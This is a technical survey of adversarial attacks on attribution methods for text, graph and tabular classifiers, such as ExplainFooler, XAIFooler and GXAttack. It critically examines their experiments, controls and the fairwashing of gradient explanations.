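*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME when numerical features are put into bins. It bears on attribution fragility only indirectly, because it changes how the data are represented rather than one person's values. Its main finding concerns LIME's own quality check, the R² of the fitted linear model, which measures how well that model matches the original near the input. R² stayed essentially constant while LIME's scores changed, so it did not reveal that the explanation had changed.

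## Attacks on explanations of text classifiers

Attackers perturb text by replacing whole words, because words come from a fixed vocabulary and cannot be changed slightly the way pixels can. A search could make small changes to a word's embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent it, but the result would usually match no word. A small perturbation of text therefore means a few substitutions that keep the sentence's meaning.

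Even a short sentence allows too many combinations of word substitutions to try them all. If each word of a 20-word sentence has 15 synonyms, there are about 3.8 million ways to replace three words. Two groups developed the two best-known attacks at about the same time. Both attacks avoid trying every combination by changing one word at a time and keeping the best sentence so far.

### ExplainFooler

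Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, introduced ExplainFooler. Its search has five steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and rank the words by how much the prediction changes.
2. Take the highest-ranked word and gather its 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together. Skip common words such as "the".
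3. Reject any candidate that is a different part of speech, that changes the predicted label, or that moves the sentence's meaning too far. A sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, judges the meaning.
4. Compute the attribution for each remaining sentence and keep the one whose attribution differs most from the original.
5. Go on to the next word, and stop when half the words are new.

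In step 4, the attacker measures the difference as either the Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores or the shift in their centre of mass, a measure that Sinha and colleagues took from the image attacks. The centre of mass works badly for methods that give some words negative scores. For example, scores of 0.5 and −0.4 at positions 0 and 1 put the centre at −0.4 / 0.1 = −4, four places before the first word.

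One of the paper's examples is the review "a sometimes tedious film", which the model classifies as negative with 98% confidence. Replacing "tedious" with "exasperating" shifts the centre of mass by 0.82 of a word position and leaves the confidence at 97%. Two more substitutions produce "a occasionally exasperating flick", with a total shift of 0.95 and a confidence of only 57%. The first substitution caused most of the shift, while the later ones mainly lowered the confidence and introduced a grammatical error. Even the first is an imperfect synonym, since "exasperating" means annoying rather than boring.

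Sinha and colleagues tested the attack on sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), news items (AG News) and full-length film reviews (IMDB). The models were DistilBERT, RoBERTa and an adversarially trained BERT, all encoders with roughly 100 million parameters that read a whole text at once and output a score for each class. The attribution methods were integrated gradients and LIME. As a control, they picked a random candidate from those that passed the same filters.

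The table gives the average rank correlation between the original and perturbed attributions on SST-2, with Euclidean distance as the attacker's objective.

| Model and method | Up to 10% of words replaced: attack | Random choice | 40–50% replaced: attack | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa, integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
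| Adversarially trained BERT, integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| DistilBERT, LIME | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa, LIME | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Adversarially trained BERT, LIME | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

With up to 10% of the words replaced, random synonyms lowered the correlation by 0.19 to 0.28, and the search lowered it by a further 0.15 to 0.20. Random replacement therefore accounted for more than half of the loss. Adversarial training did not help. On AG News, the correlation for integrated gradients at this replacement level was 0.38 for the adversarially trained model, 0.81 for DistilBERT and 0.73 for RoBERTa.

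The averages understate the damage, because Sinha and colleagues counted every negative correlation as zero. Under that rule, the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 20 words would average about 0.09, so a value of 0.14 means almost no agreement.

The LIME results are harder to interpret. An attacker who keeps whichever of up to 50 candidates changes the explanation most will tend to pick one for which LIME's sampling noise was large. Sinha and colleagues used only 500 samples per explanation, which increases this noise.

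After four substitutions on SST-2, DistilBERT's average confidence had dropped from 97% to 82%, so part of the change in its attributions may come from a real change in the output. RoBERTa's confidence stayed at 98%, yet its attributions changed about as much as DistilBERT's when few words were replaced.

### TextExplanationFooler

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) introduces a similar attack, TextExplanationFooler. The attack ranks words by how much setting each word's embedding to zero changes the attribution, rather than the prediction. It then tries 15 synonyms for each word, discards those that are a different part of speech or change the predicted label, and keeps the one that most lowers the Pearson correlation with the original attribution. The search ends when the share of replaced words reaches a limit, which Ivankay and colleagues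 varied up to 40%. The attacker needs the model's outputs and attributions but not its weights.

The experiments tested the attack on five datasets of news articles and reviews. The six models were a convolutional network, two recurrent networks and three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet), and the attribution methods were the gradient map, integrated gradients and attention weights. The attack beat random substitution for every combination. No architecture was clearly more robust for the two gradient-based methods, though the attention weights of transformers were more robust than the other explanations. Within BERT, the attention weights of later layers changed more than those of earlier ones. The paper shows these results mostly as curves, so the ranking is easier to read than the exact gaps.

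Choosing the right synonym mattered more than choosing which word to replace. The attack was only slightly weaker than the full version when it replaced words in random order with the best synonyms, but only slightly stronger than random substitution when it used the best order with random synonyms.

Unlike ExplainFooler, TextExplanationFooler has no step that rejects a sentence whose overall meaning has changed. Ivankay and colleagues measured similarity afterwards with a sentence encoder, and it stayed above 0.7 in most cases, but scores in that range still allow large changes in meaning. In a news story about Romanians who offer Donald Rumsfeld a site for a military base, the attack replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton". The label stayed "World" and the Pearson correlation fell to −0.07, but the new story is about a different person, so even a stable explanation method might reasonably explain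 it differently.

#### Better substitutes

A follow-up by the same group, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, replaced the synonym list with a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from its context. It also scores an attack by the change in attribution relative to the change in the text:

k = ((1 − r) / 2) / (1 − s)

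where r is the Pearson correlation between the attributions and s is the similarity of the two sentences, from 0 to 1. For the sentence "press the delete key", the older attack chose "newspaper the delete key", with r = 0.6 and k = 1.1. The newer one chose "hit the delete key", with r = −0.05 and k = 30. A five-token sentence became almost uncorrelated in its attribution after a substitution that few readers would notice.

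Summed over all the shares of replaced words, k was typically 30% to 50% higher for the newer attack when a sentence encoder measured the distance between texts. But a masked language model proposes words that fit the context, and these may change the meaning. In a sports story, it changed a "peek at the week" to a "peek at the playoffs", and the encoder still gave the two texts a similarity of 0.97. Such errors raise k because its denominator, the distance between the texts, stays small when the encoder misses a change of meaning.

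#### Transfer and ready-made replacement lists

TextExplanationFooler needs many queries to the model it attacks. To find out whether an attacker could avoid these queries, Ivankay and colleagues altered sentences for one model and attribution method and tested them on others. These sentences lowered the Pearson correlation more than random substitutions did, in some cases by about 0.4 when a tenth of the words had changed. They were still much less effective than a direct attack.

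They also built "semi-universal" policies, which are lists of word replacements that need no queries at attack time. To make the lists, they attacked half of a test set using all their models and attribution methods, and recorded the most common replacement for each word. An attacker goes down the list from the most frequent entry, replaces each listed word that appears in the text, and stops at the chosen limit. On the other half of the test set, this lowered the correlation for models and methods that the attacker never queried.

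Without queries, the attacker cannot check that the label has stayed the same. The lists also contain poor synonyms, such as "avowed" for "said" and "tar" for "oil" in news, and the adjective "cinematographic" for "movie" in film reviews.

### Comparing the attributions of two different sentences

Pearson correlation compares the original and perturbed sentences' scores word by word, which requires sentences of equal length, so TextExplanationFooler forbids insertions and deletions. Even a one-for-one substitution can change the number of scores, because transformers split rare words into several pieces, each with its own score. Sinha and colleagues merge the pieces by keeping the score with the largest absolute value. For pieces with scores of 0.6 and −0.4, this gives 0.6, whereas averaging would give 0.1.

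LIME usually presents its explanation as a ranked list of words, so a word that an attack replaces disappears from the list. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, gives the example of a patient who writes about feeling "really sick", having a rash and being "worried". An attack changes "really sick" to "real sickly" and "worried" to "alarmed". LIME's top seven words before and after the attack have four in common ("rash", "body", "feeling" and "over"), so the Jaccard index (intersection over union) is 4/10. But the other three words on each list are just the originals and their replacements.

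Burger's remedy pairs each replaced word with its substitute and counts the pair as a partial match, in proportion to the words' similarity. This raises the index in the example from 0.40 to 0.64.

Burger applied the correction to successful attacks on LIME explanations of DistilBERT. An attack succeeds if the similarity between the explanations falls below a threshold, here 50%. With similarity measured by the Jaccard index, the correction lowered the success rate from 88% to zero on short tweets and from 98% to 8% on descriptions of medical symptoms. With Spearman's footrule, which adds up how far each word moves in the ranking, the rate fell from 83% to 2% on the tweets and from 92% to zero on the symptom descriptions.

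These drops are probably too large, because Burger corrected the scores only after the attacks had finished searching for low uncorrected similarity. Attacks that searched for low corrected similarity might have found other substitutions. The size of the drop also depends on how word similarity is measured. Averaged over four thresholds, the Jaccard success rate on tweets fell from 54% to 1% with ordinary word vectors, but only to 34% with a thesaurus that treats two words as either synonyms or not.

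#### Leaving the important words alone

Replacing the top-ranked words in an explanation naturally changes the explanation, so XAIFooler, an attack on LIME introduced in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023), never replaces them. The paper criticises ExplainFooler for allowing these replacements and for using too few LIME samples.

XAIFooler also uses a measure suited to lists with different words, rank-biased overlap:

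RBO = (1 − p) · Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · (shared words among the top d) / d

The sum runs over every depth d of the lists, and p lies between 0 and 1. A smaller p puts more weight on the first few words. In one example, the attack changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" in a patient's description. The predicted diagnosis stayed the same, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh in the explanation.

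Burger and colleagues also measured how much LIME varies on unchanged text. The table shows the share of top words that remained, using the top five for film reviews, the top three for symptom descriptions and the top two for tweets. Each range covers DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa.

| Text | Same text, new LIME run | Random substitutions | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, about 230 words | 82–83% | 78–84% | 72–75% |
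| Symptom descriptions, about 29 words | 76–88% | 77–85% | 67–74% |
| Tweets, about 11 words | 87–93% | 72–79% | 71–78% |

On film reviews, XAIFooler removed about ten percentage points more of the top words than LIME's own noise did. On tweets, it did barely better than random substitutions. LIME explanations of text are therefore vulnerable to a careful attacker, but by this measure much less so than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

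### Larger language models in 2026

All the transformers in these attacks date from 2018 and 2019. Many organisations now classify text with decoder models such as Llama and Qwen, which predict the word that follows a prompt. To classify a review, the user asks the model for a label and compares the probabilities of the possible answers.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, compared BERT and RoBERTa with four decoders of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They scored words by occlusion, deleting one at a time, and measured the flip rate, which is how often a perturbation changed the top-scoring word. They perturbed 200 texts from each of SST-2, AG News and IMDB with typos, deleted words, reordered words, synonyms, and translation into German and back. The perturbations were random, so the results concern everyday noise rather than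 an attacker.

| Perturbation | Flip rate, encoders | Flip rate, decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 83% | 20% |
| Reordered words | 69% | 22% |
| Synonyms or back-translation | about 3% | about 2% |
| All kinds, including typos | 47% | 12.5% |

When Zhang and colleagues kept only the cases in which the prediction stayed the same, the gap between encoders and decoders remained, with flip rates of about 47% for both encoders and 7.5% to 13% for the decoders. Among the decoders, the flip rate fell with size, from about 15% at 7 to 8 billion parameters to 8% at 70 billion. The encoders are far smaller than any of the decoders, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

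The definition of a flip raises a more serious doubt, because the formula identifies the top word by its position in the text. If that word is in the middle of a 200-word review and someone deletes ten words at random, its position stays the same only if all ten come later, which happens about once in a thousand times. By this definition, nearly any model should have a high flip rate for deleted words. Either the software matched words instead of positions, or the decoders' top word was very often at the start of the text. The second could happen without any stable reasoning. If a model is so confident that no single deletion changes its probability, every word scores zero, and the rule for ties picks the leftmost word.

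The synonym and back-translation rows are the closest to the earlier attacks, and the two kinds of model hardly differ in them. The top word can stay in place while the order of the others changes, so a 3% flip rate for encoders can look mild beside the rank correlations for random synonyms in the ExplainFooler tests.

#### Paraphrases on BERT-family models

In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on SST-2 and IMDB. They gave each word a 20% chance of being replaced with a random synonym from a thesaurus, and computed SHAP scores before and after. On SST-2 test sentences, their stability score fell from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT and from 0.200 to 0.179 for RoBERTa.

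The stability score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of different sentences with the same label, computed once for the originals and once for the paraphrases. It never compares a sentence with its own paraphrase. If paraphrasing reversed the sign of every SHAP score, the similarity between each pair of sentences would stay the same, and so would the stability score. The procedure also does not remove paraphrases that change the predicted label. The fall in the score is therefore only weak evidence that attributions are fragile.

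#### Attributions for generated text

When a decoder generates text, each generated word has its own attribution. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, propose a method for this case that combines attention, second derivatives and the effect of masking each token. To test its stability, they matched corresponding words in active and passive versions of a sentence and computed the rank correlation between their attributions. They also added random noise to the embeddings. Their method was the most stable in both tests on a 14-billion-parameter model. However, they did not search for the worst perturbation in either test, and noisy embeddings usually don't correspond to real text. They also do not state that the model had to predict the same next word for the active and passive versions.

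*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that when prompts are paraphrased, its method, RISE, has an average rank correlation of 0.69 and an overlap of 0.86 among the top five items. RISE is designed to give less weight to redundant parts of a prompt, and its rankings are less stable than those of some other methods. The paper presents this as an acceptable tradeoff, since a method that spreads importance across repeated information can produce stable rankings without identifying which information the output depended on.

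## Attacks on explanations for graphs and tables

An edge in a network is either present or absent, and a table column for occupation holds a category, so an attacker cannot change either one slightly. Attackers make a few discrete changes, such as removing an edge or replacing one occupation with another. The significance of their results depends on whether the altered input can still be treated as equivalent to the original.

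### What a graph neural network predicts and what its explainer returns

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as atoms connected by bonds or users connected by friendships. A graph neural network (GNN) predicts a label for one node (such as whether a user is malicious) or for the whole graph (such as whether a molecule causes mutations). Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it. Each layer of the network combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after two layers a node's prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away.

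A GNN explainer returns the few edges that mattered most to the prediction. The most widely studied kind works as follows:

1. Give every edge a mask value between 0 and 1, and weaken the edge accordingly.
2. Adjust the mask values by gradient descent so that the GNN still predicts the same label while most of the values shrink.
3. Return the k edges with the highest values, called the explanatory edges.

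### An attack that changes two edges

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, attacked three explainers of this kind, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT. The attacker knows the explainer's loss function and the edges the explainer returned, but not the edges' mask values or the explainer's internal parameters. Li and colleagues describe this as limited knowledge, but the attack still requires access to the GNN, because the attacker minimises the loss by gradient descent and the loss contains the GNN's prediction.

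The attacker may add or delete edges under four conditions:

- The original explanatory edges stay in the graph. Otherwise the attacker could simply delete them.
- The number of changes stays within a budget.
- The graph keeps nearly the same distribution of degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges.
- The GNN still predicts the correct label.

The attack has two versions, which differ in how they choose edges. The loss-based version holds the mask values of the original explanatory edges fixed and learns masks for everything else. It deletes the existing edges that help the prediction most and adds the missing edges that would hurt it most.

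The deduction-based version estimates the total mask value that the explainer will give to the original explanatory edges. The explainer raises an edge's mask value as long as this lowers the loss, so the total is roughly proportional to how much the loss drops when those edges' values rise from 0 to a high level, averaged over four levels between 0.7 and 1. The attacker looks for changes to the graph that make this drop smaller.

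Both versions then try every way of splitting the budget between deletions and additions. With a budget of two, the options are two deletions, two additions, or one of each. The attacker discards any graph that breaks a condition and keeps the one whose explanation changed most.

The table shows the average share of explanatory edges that the attack replaced. The molecules come from MUTAG, a dataset labelled by whether each compound causes mutations in a bacterium. The discussion threads come from Reddit, and the product network links items that Amazon customers bought together. The attack could change at most two edges in each molecule (about 97 edges on average) or thread (about 152 on average), and at most ten in the product network (about 126,000 edges).

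| Data and explainer | Random changes | Loss-based attack | Deduction-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, GNNExplainer | 35% | 63% | 65% |
| Molecules, PGExplainer | 45% | 65% | 65% |
| Molecules, GSAT | 26% | 69% | 70% |
| Threads, GNNExplainer | 33% | 48% | 48% |
| Threads, GSAT | 27% | 50% | 57% |
| Products, GNNExplainer | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| Products, PGExplainer | 8% | 36% | 36% |
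| Products, GSAT | 12% | 31% | 32% |

Changing two edges replaced an average of 70% of the explanatory edges for GSAT over 40 molecules, which is the paper's headline result. Two random changes that met the same conditions replaced 26%, so the search accounts for 44 of the 70 points. For PGExplainer on the same molecules, it accounts for 20 of 65 points. Some of the replacement after random changes may not come from the changed edges, because PGExplainer and GSAT learn their masks with random draws. The experiments had no control that explained an unchanged graph twice.

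The altered graphs also changed the output of four explainers that work differently. Depending on the dataset, the deduction-based attack replaced 34% to 55% of the explanatory edges of a gradient-based explainer, while random changes replaced 13% to 19%. For GraphSVX, which fits a simpler model to the GNN, the attack replaced 26% to 50%, while random changes replaced 11% to 21%.

In another test, the attacker did not know the explainer's loss and used a generic one instead. On molecules with PGExplainer, this attack replaced 49% of the explanatory edges, while a simpler attack, which deletes the non-explanatory edges with the highest mask values, replaced 56%. This is an exception to Li and colleagues' claim that the generic-loss attack still beat their simple baselines.

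### GXAttack and its gradient-based search

In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Geisler and colleagues, 2024), the attacker knows everything about the GNN and the explainer. The attack, GXAttack, targets PGExplainer, partly because an earlier comparison found that its explanations were the least unstable.

Gradient ascent cannot work directly on edges that are either present or absent, so GXAttack gives each pair of nodes a flip probability between 0 and 1. At a flip probability of 0.2, the network receives an edge of strength 0.8 between connected nodes and 0.2 between unconnected ones. This relaxation makes gradient ascent possible, as softplus does in attacks on images. The attacker then runs 100 steps of gradient ascent on the sum of two terms, one rewarding an unchanged prediction and the other a different explanation. After each step, the attacker scales the probabilities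 back so that their sum stays within the budget. At the end, the attacker draws the flips at random from these probabilities.

Li, Geisler and colleagues tested GXAttack on seven artificial graphs with 59 to 1,018 nodes. Each graph contained planted shapes, such as houses, that determined the labels, so the correct explanation was known. They scored each explanation by the intersection over union between its top quarter of edges and the planted shape. The attack could make up to 15 flips, or 10 on the smallest graph, and used 3.3 to 7.0 on average. It lowered the score by 0.09 to 0.27, for example from 0.64 to 0.38 on a graph of 299 nodes. At most 0.2% of the nodes changed label.

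Fifteen random flips lowered the accuracy by at most 0.04, but they are a weak control because a graph of 299 nodes has 44,551 node pairs, and most random flips land too far from the target node to affect a two-layer network's output there. On that graph, the attack changed the probability of the predicted class by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.009 for the random flips. Some of the change in the explanation may therefore reflect a real change in the model's output.

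A larger doubt is that much of the measured damage may come from the added edges enlarging the graph. The paper includes a control that picks edges at random as its "explanation". This control cannot be misled, yet its accuracy fell by 21% to 44% of its original value on all six graphs where the paper reports it. PGExplainer's accuracy fell by 30% to 46% on the same graphs. A likely reason is that each added edge brings the new neighbour's own edges within two steps of the target. The top quarter then contains more edges, and most of the extra ones lie outside the planted shape. The same doubt applies to the transfer results, in which GNNExplainer, Grad-CAM and GNN-LRP, a version of LRP for graphs, all fell from about 0.71 to 0.40 on the 299-node graph.

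It is also unclear how much the search responds to the explanation. The results hardly changed when Li, Geisler and colleagues varied the weight of the explanation term from 0.000001 to 10. The term rewards a low cosine similarity between the old and new explanations, but on six of the seven graphs, random flips lowered this similarity more than the attack did.

### Whether a graph with two changed edges is the same graph

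Li, Geisler and colleagues hypothesise that small changes which preserve the prediction very likely preserve the essence of what the model learned. Li, Pang and colleagues rely on two standard measures of graph similarity, which were both above 0.95 for every graph altered with the deduction-based attack.

Measures such as degree distribution describe the overall shape of a graph but not what its edges mean. Suppose an attacker deletes an edge between two nodes of degree 3 and adds one between two nodes of degree 2. The first pair now has degree 2 and the second has degree 3, so the degree distribution is unchanged. If the graph is a molecule, however, the result is a different compound, perhaps an impossible one, and a different compound could reasonably need a different explanation.

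Adding two edges is a more plausible small change in a social network. Li, Pang and colleagues imagine a malicious user who befriends ordinary users so that the explainer attributes the GNN's prediction to those friendships and an investigator flags innocent people. The user could do this in practice and would still be the same person afterwards. The new explanation may still be correct, because the GNN may have used the new edges.

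A single edge can also have a large local effect. In the type of GNN that both groups used, the connection between nodes u and v has weight 1/√((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1)), where d is the degree. If a node with three neighbours gains a fourth, the contribution of each existing neighbour falls by 11% and the node's own contribution falls by 20%. A few flips in a graph with 970 edges can therefore substantially change the target node's neighbourhood.

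Another branch of research treats the same edits as informative because the edited graph is a different case from the original. A counterfactual explanation lists the changes to an input that would change the prediction. *ATEX-CF* (2026) combines this idea with attacks on GNN predictions, noting that counterfactual explanations have mostly deleted edges, while attacks often add them.

#### A guarantee by majority vote

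The group behind the 2024 attack has also built a defence. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, report that two earlier defences failed against their attack, and propose XGNNCert:

1. A hash function, which turns each pair of node numbers into a fixed but random-looking number, sorts all possible edges into T groups.
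2. For each group, the method builds one graph from the input's real edges in that group, plus every possible edge from some of the other groups.
3. The GNN and the explainer run on all T graphs. The label with the most votes wins, and so do the edges that most often score highly.

Each changed edge belongs to only one group, so it alters only one of the T graphs, and M changed edges alter at most M. If the winners lead by a large enough margin, no attack of that size can overturn the vote. On one synthetic dataset, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two of the five true explanatory edges would remain after any change of, on average, 6.2 edges.

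This guarantee has two drawbacks. The explanation describes the voting system, not the original GNN. The hash also depends on how the nodes are numbered, so renumbering the nodes of the same graph can change the prediction and the explanation.

### Choosing a distance for a table

Limiting the change in each value to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale works for photographs because every value is a colour intensity. A row in a table might hold an age in years, an income in dollars and an occupation, and there is no obvious way to compare the size of a change in one with the size of a change in another.

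A common way to measure distance between table rows is to divide each numerical column by its standard deviation and one-hot encode the categories. One-hot encoding gives each possible category its own entry, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. Changing the occupation then switches one entry off and another on, which moves the row a Euclidean distance of √2, or about 1.41. If ages have a standard deviation of 13 years, this equals an age difference of about 18 years. If ages are instead divided by their full range, the largest possible age difference is 1, which is less than a change of occupation. The choice of scaling therefore changes which rows count as neighbours, and with them the local Lipschitz estimate or max-sensitivity.

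When columns are correlated, such as a person's total debt and monthly repayment, raising one without the other can also produce a row that no real person would have. The model never saw such rows in training, so its behaviour on them is weak evidence of how stable its explanations are for real people.

#### Comparing real neighbours

Comparing only people already in the data avoids invented rows. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this by applying the finite-sample version of their local Lipschitz estimate to records of defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool US courts have used to predict reoffending. They trained a logistic regression and explained its predictions with LIME and SHAP. From about 600 people in the test set, they then picked the pair with the highest estimate among those at most 0.1 apart.

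The pair shown in the paper is an extreme case chosen from up to 180,000 pairs, so it cannot indicate how common such differences are. The distance limit of 0.1 also depends on the encoding. The paper describes the COMPAS columns as categorical, and with ordinary one-hot encoding, two defendants who differed in a single category would be 1.41 apart. Some other scaling must have brought different people within 0.1 of each other, but the paper does not specify it. A logistic regression applies the same weights to every defendant, so a sharp difference in explanations between close neighbours would probably come from LIME and SHAP themselves, for example from random sampling.

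#### Staying close to the data

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* perturbs rows but tries to keep them realistic. It first removes highly correlated columns and trains the network on the rest. It then moves each row towards a typical row from a nearby cluster, a method Vascotto and colleagues also used in 2025. Removing columns makes the perturbed rows more plausible, but the results apply to a network trained without those columns, which may not be the one an organisation would use.

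One-hot encoding also distorts the comparison of explanations. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP all give a score of zero to any zero entry. For a column with four categories, three scores are therefore always zero, and these ties affect the rank correlation. The procedure avoids this by keeping only the score of the category that applies.

The paper merges the three methods' explanations in two ways, by combining their rankings and by averaging their scores. It counts a row as non-robust if the average rank correlation between its explanation and those of its perturbed copies is below 0.8. The table shows the share of non-robust rows for five of the eight datasets.

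| Dataset | Columns used | Non-robust, combined rankings | Non-robust, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean data | 8 numerical | 15% | 31% |
| Breast cancer | 15 numerical | 26% | 0% |
| Bank marketing | 5 numerical, 9 categorical | 28% | 39% |
| White wine | 9 numerical | 66% | 33% |
| Mushrooms | 21 categorical | 99% | 100% |

Measured robustness depends heavily on the merging method. Among the 50 breast cancer rows, 13 were non-robust by one method and none by the other. On the mushroom data, explanations were almost never robust, although the network classified every training example correctly. Each of the 21 mushroom columns had a 15% chance of taking its value from another typical row, so about three columns could change at once, and no column could change by only a small amount.

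Unstable explanations sometimes coincided with uncertain predictions. On a table of credit applications, three networks of similar accuracy disagreed on 44% of the rows with non-robust explanations and 18% of the rows with robust ones. There was no such gap on the breast cancer data. None of these perturbations came from an attacker.

### Attackers in computer security

Models that classify tabular security data face real adversaries, since someone who writes malware or runs a phishing site controls part of the input and may want to mislead the analyst who reads the explanation. In *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020) designed a black-box attack on gradient-based explanations and tested it on three security datasets, each with its own model. They report that the attack can mislead the classifier and the explanation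 together, or only the explanation while the classifier's output stays the same.

The second goal matches the attacks on saliency maps, but in security it mainly helps an attacker who expects to be caught. An attacker whose phishing site is still flagged gains little unless a false explanation leads the analyst to dismiss the alert or block the wrong thing. The first goal is more directly useful, because an analyst who checks the explanation of a wrong "harmless" verdict would find nothing suspicious.

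*Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) extended this work to SHAP and LIME as well as integrated gradients, with six attack procedures for detectors of phishing, malware, network intrusion and fraudulent websites.

For tabular data, the size of a perturbation matters less than which features the attacker can change. The owner of a phishing site can easily make its web address much longer but cannot make its domain even slightly older. A limit on perturbation size that treats both features alike would therefore allow impossible changes to the domain's age and rule out some easy changes to the address.

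### Few possible changes, each of them large

A single change to a graph or table is large, so even random changes alter explanations a lot. A fair control therefore makes the same number of random changes as the attack, in places where they can affect the model.

Explainers are easier to test exhaustively on categorical tables than on photographs, which have far too many allowed perturbations to list. A row with 20 categorical columns of five values each has only 80 possible changes to one column and 3,040 possible changes to two. A tester can explain every one of these changed rows and report the exact worst case.

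A tester could check every perturbation of one or two edge flips on a small graph, first discarding the graphs whose label changes and then running the explainer on the rest. The smallest graph in the GXAttack experiments has 59 nodes, which gives 1,711 possible single flips and about 1.5 million pairs of flips. Li, Pang and colleagues proved that their attack problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, but the difficulty comes from budgets that grow with the graph. Checking every change would take far too long for the product network, which has 126,000 edges, or for any table with many numerical columns.

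## Whether the method or the model is at fault

Even finding the worst perturbation for every input would not show whether the attribution method or the model is at fault. When the two-sensor alarm's readings change from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51), its gradient map changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). One could blame the alarm, because its response to the sensors really does switch there. One could blame the gradient, because it does little to explain why the alarm went off. Or one could argue that any map covers only part of what produced a prediction, so maps can differ while the prediction stays the same. The answer determines whether to retrain the network, replace the attribution method or use several methods at once.

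### Each map is right about its own input

Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network. A gradient map describes the network's response at one input, and a perturbed image is a different input with its own map. Both maps are correct, so the method is "doing what it is supposed to do". If the maps differ greatly, the network responds very differently to two images that look the same.

The remedies they suggest therefore change the network or its input. One is to limit how nonlinear the network can become during training. Another is to replace each pixel value with a coarse code. With 16 levels, for example, red values of 120 and 125 would have the same code, so a change from one to the other would not reach the network, but a change from 127 to 128 would.

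Curvature-reducing training supports this view, because the same gradient formula gave much steadier maps on the less curved networks of Dombrowski and colleagues. But computing a formula correctly does not clear a method of blame, since a useless method that highlights pixels with even values also computes its formula correctly. One must also show that the formula measures what the user wants to know. The network also cannot be the only cause, as integrated gradients was harder to attack than the gradient map on the same SqueezeNet.

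### Slopes that training never fixed

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) presents the best argument against the method. Realistic photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so they occupy a thin, curved slice of the space of all possible images, called a manifold. Because every training example lies on the manifold, training fixes how the class score changes along it but leaves the score's slopes in directions that lead off it largely undetermined. Most directions lead off the manifold, so these arbitrary slopes make up most of a gradient map.

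Suppose, for example, that the alarm's two sensors hang in the same room and always show the same reading, so that all real data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. The larger reading, the first reading alone and the average of the two are then equal on all of it, so no training example could distinguish these three functions. But the gradient is (1, 0) for the first reading alone and (½, ½) for the average, while for the larger reading it switches between (1, 0) and (0, 1) across the line. The swap that reverses the alarm's map also moves the readings at right angles to the line, the one direction about which the data contain no information.

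Anders and colleagues prove a general version for gradient maps, gradient times input and a simple form of LRP. For any classifier with bounded slopes and any target map, there is another classifier that gives the same output at every point on the slice, so its test accuracy is identical, but whose maps differ from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. D is the number of input values, and d is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. The second classifier has the same slopes as the original in the d directions along the slice, and its slopes in the other D − d directions are set to match the target.

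The limit assumes scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If images with 3,072 values varied in 30 ways, the limit would be about 0.01, which allows a typical error of 0.1 per score. This error is small compared with the scores of the brightest pixels, but it could be larger than most of the scores in a map where most are close to zero.

Their loan example illustrates the problem without a theorem. A bank scores applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, so the model discriminates heavily against women. The bank adds a third feature, tax, which is always 0.4 × income, and then adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. The added term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and the explanation suggests that the bank looked only at finances.

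The remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the slice. For the loan model, this gives about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) both before and after the manipulation, with gender ranked first. In the alarm example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become (½, ½), so the fragility disappears.

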